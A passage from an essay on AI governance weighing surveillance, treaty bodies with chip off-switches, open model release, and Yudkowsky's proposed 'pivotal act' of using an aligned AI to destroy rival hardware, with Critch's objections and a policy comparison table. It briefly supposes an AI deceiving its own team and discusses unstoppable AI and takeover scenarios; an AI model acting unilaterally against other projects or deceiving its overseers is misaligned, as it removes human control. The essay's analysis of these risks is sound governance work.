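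A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay replies that Bostrom makes a narrower claim than the essay suggests, namely that near-total surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious act could kill billions. The commenter adds that the case for such surveillance is only as strong as that hypothesis is probable. The essay accepts that moderate, targeted policing of the most dangerous technologies could help. The two sides disagree less about what to do now than about what a vulnerable world would require.

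In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes finding the black balls in advance by mapping which technologies lead to which others. He also argues that totalitarian control may create more of the people it is meant to stop. His example is the scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is brutalized during China's Cultural Revolution and invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence of how common such a reaction would be, but even a few more people like her could matter if one of them could destroy a city.

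A map of technologies might also miss the worst dangers, and one detailed enough to find them might show people how to cause them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would probably never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry to know that magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, anyone could set the planet alight.

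Much less intrusive control may be enough for AI for now, because inspectors can watch data centers instead of people. Barnett and Scher recommend building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere, before deciding whether to use it. Someone could later abuse this power, as with Bostrom's standby system, but it would be a power over machines rather than people. That difference would shrink if people learned to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

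### Is a treaty body with one power a singleton?

Suppose a treaty body's only power was to shut down any data center that trained an AI above a set size. It would not be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, which requires both supremacy over every challenger and control of matters such as taxes and territory.

Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement to postpone superintelligence would meet neither condition. An executive council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run it. Each country would also check compliance for itself, and the council would rely on its members to act against violators. If China withdrew, the council would have no army of its own to stop it.

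Now suppose the body had its own forces, strong enough to shut down a data center in any country. Its legal mandate would still be narrow, but an army that could defeat every state to enforce a rule about AI could also do so to collect taxes. Bostrom's conditions concern what an agency can do, so this body would probably be a singleton even if it never exceeded its mandate.

A remote off switch in every AI chip would be a harder case. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips to show what the chips are doing, and engineers might add a way to disable the chips too. If a country's hospitals, factories and army all depended on AI, the holder of the switch might be able to dictate its taxes or borders by threatening to turn off its chips, even though the switch could not be used to occupy the country. The holder's power could therefore be narrow when states signed the treaty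 and become general as their economies came to depend on AI.

The best protection is for several states to supply the force and hold the keys, and for each to be able to withdraw its share. This would also weaken the ban, since a state could leave and resume building AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they expect less of that risk than on the current path. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under both a worldwide halt and light regulation. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt, so a critic of world government might well rate the halt as riskier.

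### Does spreading AI make the world safer?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals can run and modify the model, so the developer can no longer use exclusive control of it to dominate them. But publishing the weights also increases the number of people who might turn the model into something nobody can stop, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

Bostrom connects the second effect to the "unilateralist's curse": if many actors can each take a step alone, someone will probably take it even if nearly all judge it unwise. Suppose each actor with a powerful AI has an independent 1% chance of deploying something unstoppable. The chance that at least one does is about 5% with five actors, 40% with 50 and more than 99% with 500.

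Giving more actors access to AI may still be worthwhile if it greatly reduces the danger of domination. Suppose one actor with exclusive access would have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, equal access for *n* actors would reduce that danger to 50%/*n*, and each actor would have a 1% chance of deploying an AI that no one could stop. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the combined risk is lowest with about seven actors. With a 5% chance of unstoppable deployment per actor, the best number is about three, and with a 0.1% chance, it is about 22. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the right amount of sharing depends on what an AI can do. For example, a model that could never become prepotent could be shared with everyone.

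A leading developer can release its older models and keep the best ones. This limits the danger of misuse but does little to prevent a decisive advantage. Releasing models would remove the developer's advantage only if they were nearly as good as its best ones, and those are the models most likely to be dangerous.

Companies could let many people use an AI by selling access to it, without releasing the system itself. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for biology, in which a few closely monitored providers would make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. An AI company can likewise watch for misuse and cut off a customer. But the company still controls the system, and so does any government that controls the company. Selling access therefore reduces the danger from careless users more than the danger of domination.

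Supporters of wide release also hope that defenders will benefit more than attackers. Barnett and Scher discuss "defensive acceleration", Vitalik Buterin's 2023 term for investing heavily in technologies that protect people. They are pessimistic about it because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Market incentives are another obstacle, because companies can rarely charge everyone who benefits from a safer world. Nielsen suggests that governments might tax AI companies for the harm their models cause, including models they release openly. Such a tax could discourage ordinary harms, but nobody could collect it after an AI had made the Earth unsurvivable, so it would have to be based on estimated risk.

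Releasing dangerous AI freely might also lead to the central control that supporters of free release want to avoid. Bostrom thinks if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He adds that a careful surveillance system built in calm times could prevent a worse one built in a panic. Similarly, moderate limits on AI today might make extreme ones less likely after a disaster.

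### Should the first safe AI stop all the others?

Some people have proposed using a decisive advantage to prevent the deployment of an unsafe AI. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "pivotal act" for using an aligned AI to unilaterally halt all competing AI projects. His best-known example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI.

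The argument assumes that AGI could kill everyone unless its makers align it very carefully. If the first team succeeds but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI later. The first team should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Yudkowsky also argues that no mild measure would be enough, because any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else would also be dangerous.

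This last point makes the plan especially risky, because a team that trusted an AI powerful enough to destroy the world's chips might be deploying a prepotent AI to prevent another. Destroying the chips once would not be enough, since other countries could rebuild their factories. The team would have to keep watching them and be ready to strike again, so a pivotal act might require a permanent singleton.

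In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) accepts that AGI is dangerous and that someone must stop unsafe projects, but denies that the first team to build AGI should stop them by force. He argues that planning to do so would cause harm years before the plan was carried out. Other companies would fear an attack and race to build AGI first. The team would need employees willing to act against the rest of the world, and those employees might come to distrust one another too. If the team built AGI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it, perhaps using an AI that was deceiving the team.

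Critch also thinks the argument wrongly assumes that the team must do everything itself. Before it had AGI, the team would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help to regulate AI. Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, such as devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build them.

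One commenter answered that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that people who favor a pivotal act usually expect governments to ignore the danger, which is pessimism rather than a logical mistake. Another asked why the leading project would have to stop the others when it could deter attacks and help people defend themselves with vaccines, but later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake one that spent time and money on safety.

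In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the work among many institutions. Companies and states could each build part of an "AI immune system" that included better computer security and a network of electromagnetic pulse devices to shut down rogue AI. Others would have less reason to panic because no single actor would suddenly change the world.

One commenter, whom another commenter took to be Yudkowsky, asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" behind these devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any effective plan would be. Other readers objected that software complex enough to recognize a rogue AI could probably be hacked, and that a false alarm might lead one country to attack a computer in another.

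These replies show that Critch's alternative could lead back to the problem of worldwide control. But if each state kept command of the devices on its own territory, the network would not be a singleton, and it would not stop a state that protected its own rogue project. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether enough states can be persuaded in time.

Events since 2022 partly support Critch. As AI has grown more capable, company employees have asked for international tools to slow it down, and the British prime minister has called for a worldwide agreement to keep humans in control. Neither step has yet stopped a project, so Yudkowsky's pessimism remains reasonable too. Critch's warning about racing applies whichever of them is right, because a government that heard of a plan to destroy its computers would have good reason to build AGI first or to attack.

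### Comparing six policies

Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war, misuse and losing control of AI as low under a worldwide halt. They expect threats of sabotage to carry a high risk of war, but only a medium risk of losing control because the threats would slow AI development. They do not rate decisive advantage separately, although a policy can affect it differently from the other dangers.

The table shows how six policies would probably change the chance of each outcome. The last column covers good singletons as well as bad ones, and a question mark means the effect could easily go the other way.

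| Policy | Prepotent AI | Decisive advantage | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban on superintelligence | Less likely: nobody may train the most powerful systems | Less likely (?): leaders must stop, but a secret project would face no competition | More likely (?): enforcement needs worldwide monitoring, though states may keep control of it |
| Single international project | Less likely (?): fewer teams could deploy one, but the project itself might | More likely: its members would share a large lead over everyone else | More likely: the project could become a world government |
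| Open release of models | More likely: more people could deploy one, and nobody could recall it | Less likely (?): rivals get similar AI, unless the leader keeps better models | Less likely (?): power stays dispersed, but a disaster could create demand for central control |
| Sabotage deterrence | Less likely (?): large projects slow down, but some may hide | Less likely (?): rivals attack a project before it wins, if they can find it | Less likely (?): several powers remain, unless a war leaves one victor |
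| Paced development | Less likely: developers have more time to find dangers | Less likely (?): a lead has less time to grow, but a rival that doesn't slow down could pull ahead | Little change: waiting periods don't require a world authority |
| Limits on company power | Little change (?): many small companies could still form a production web | Less likely (?): no company can dominate, but its government might take over the power | Less likely (?): a company would find it harder to seize a state and then the world |
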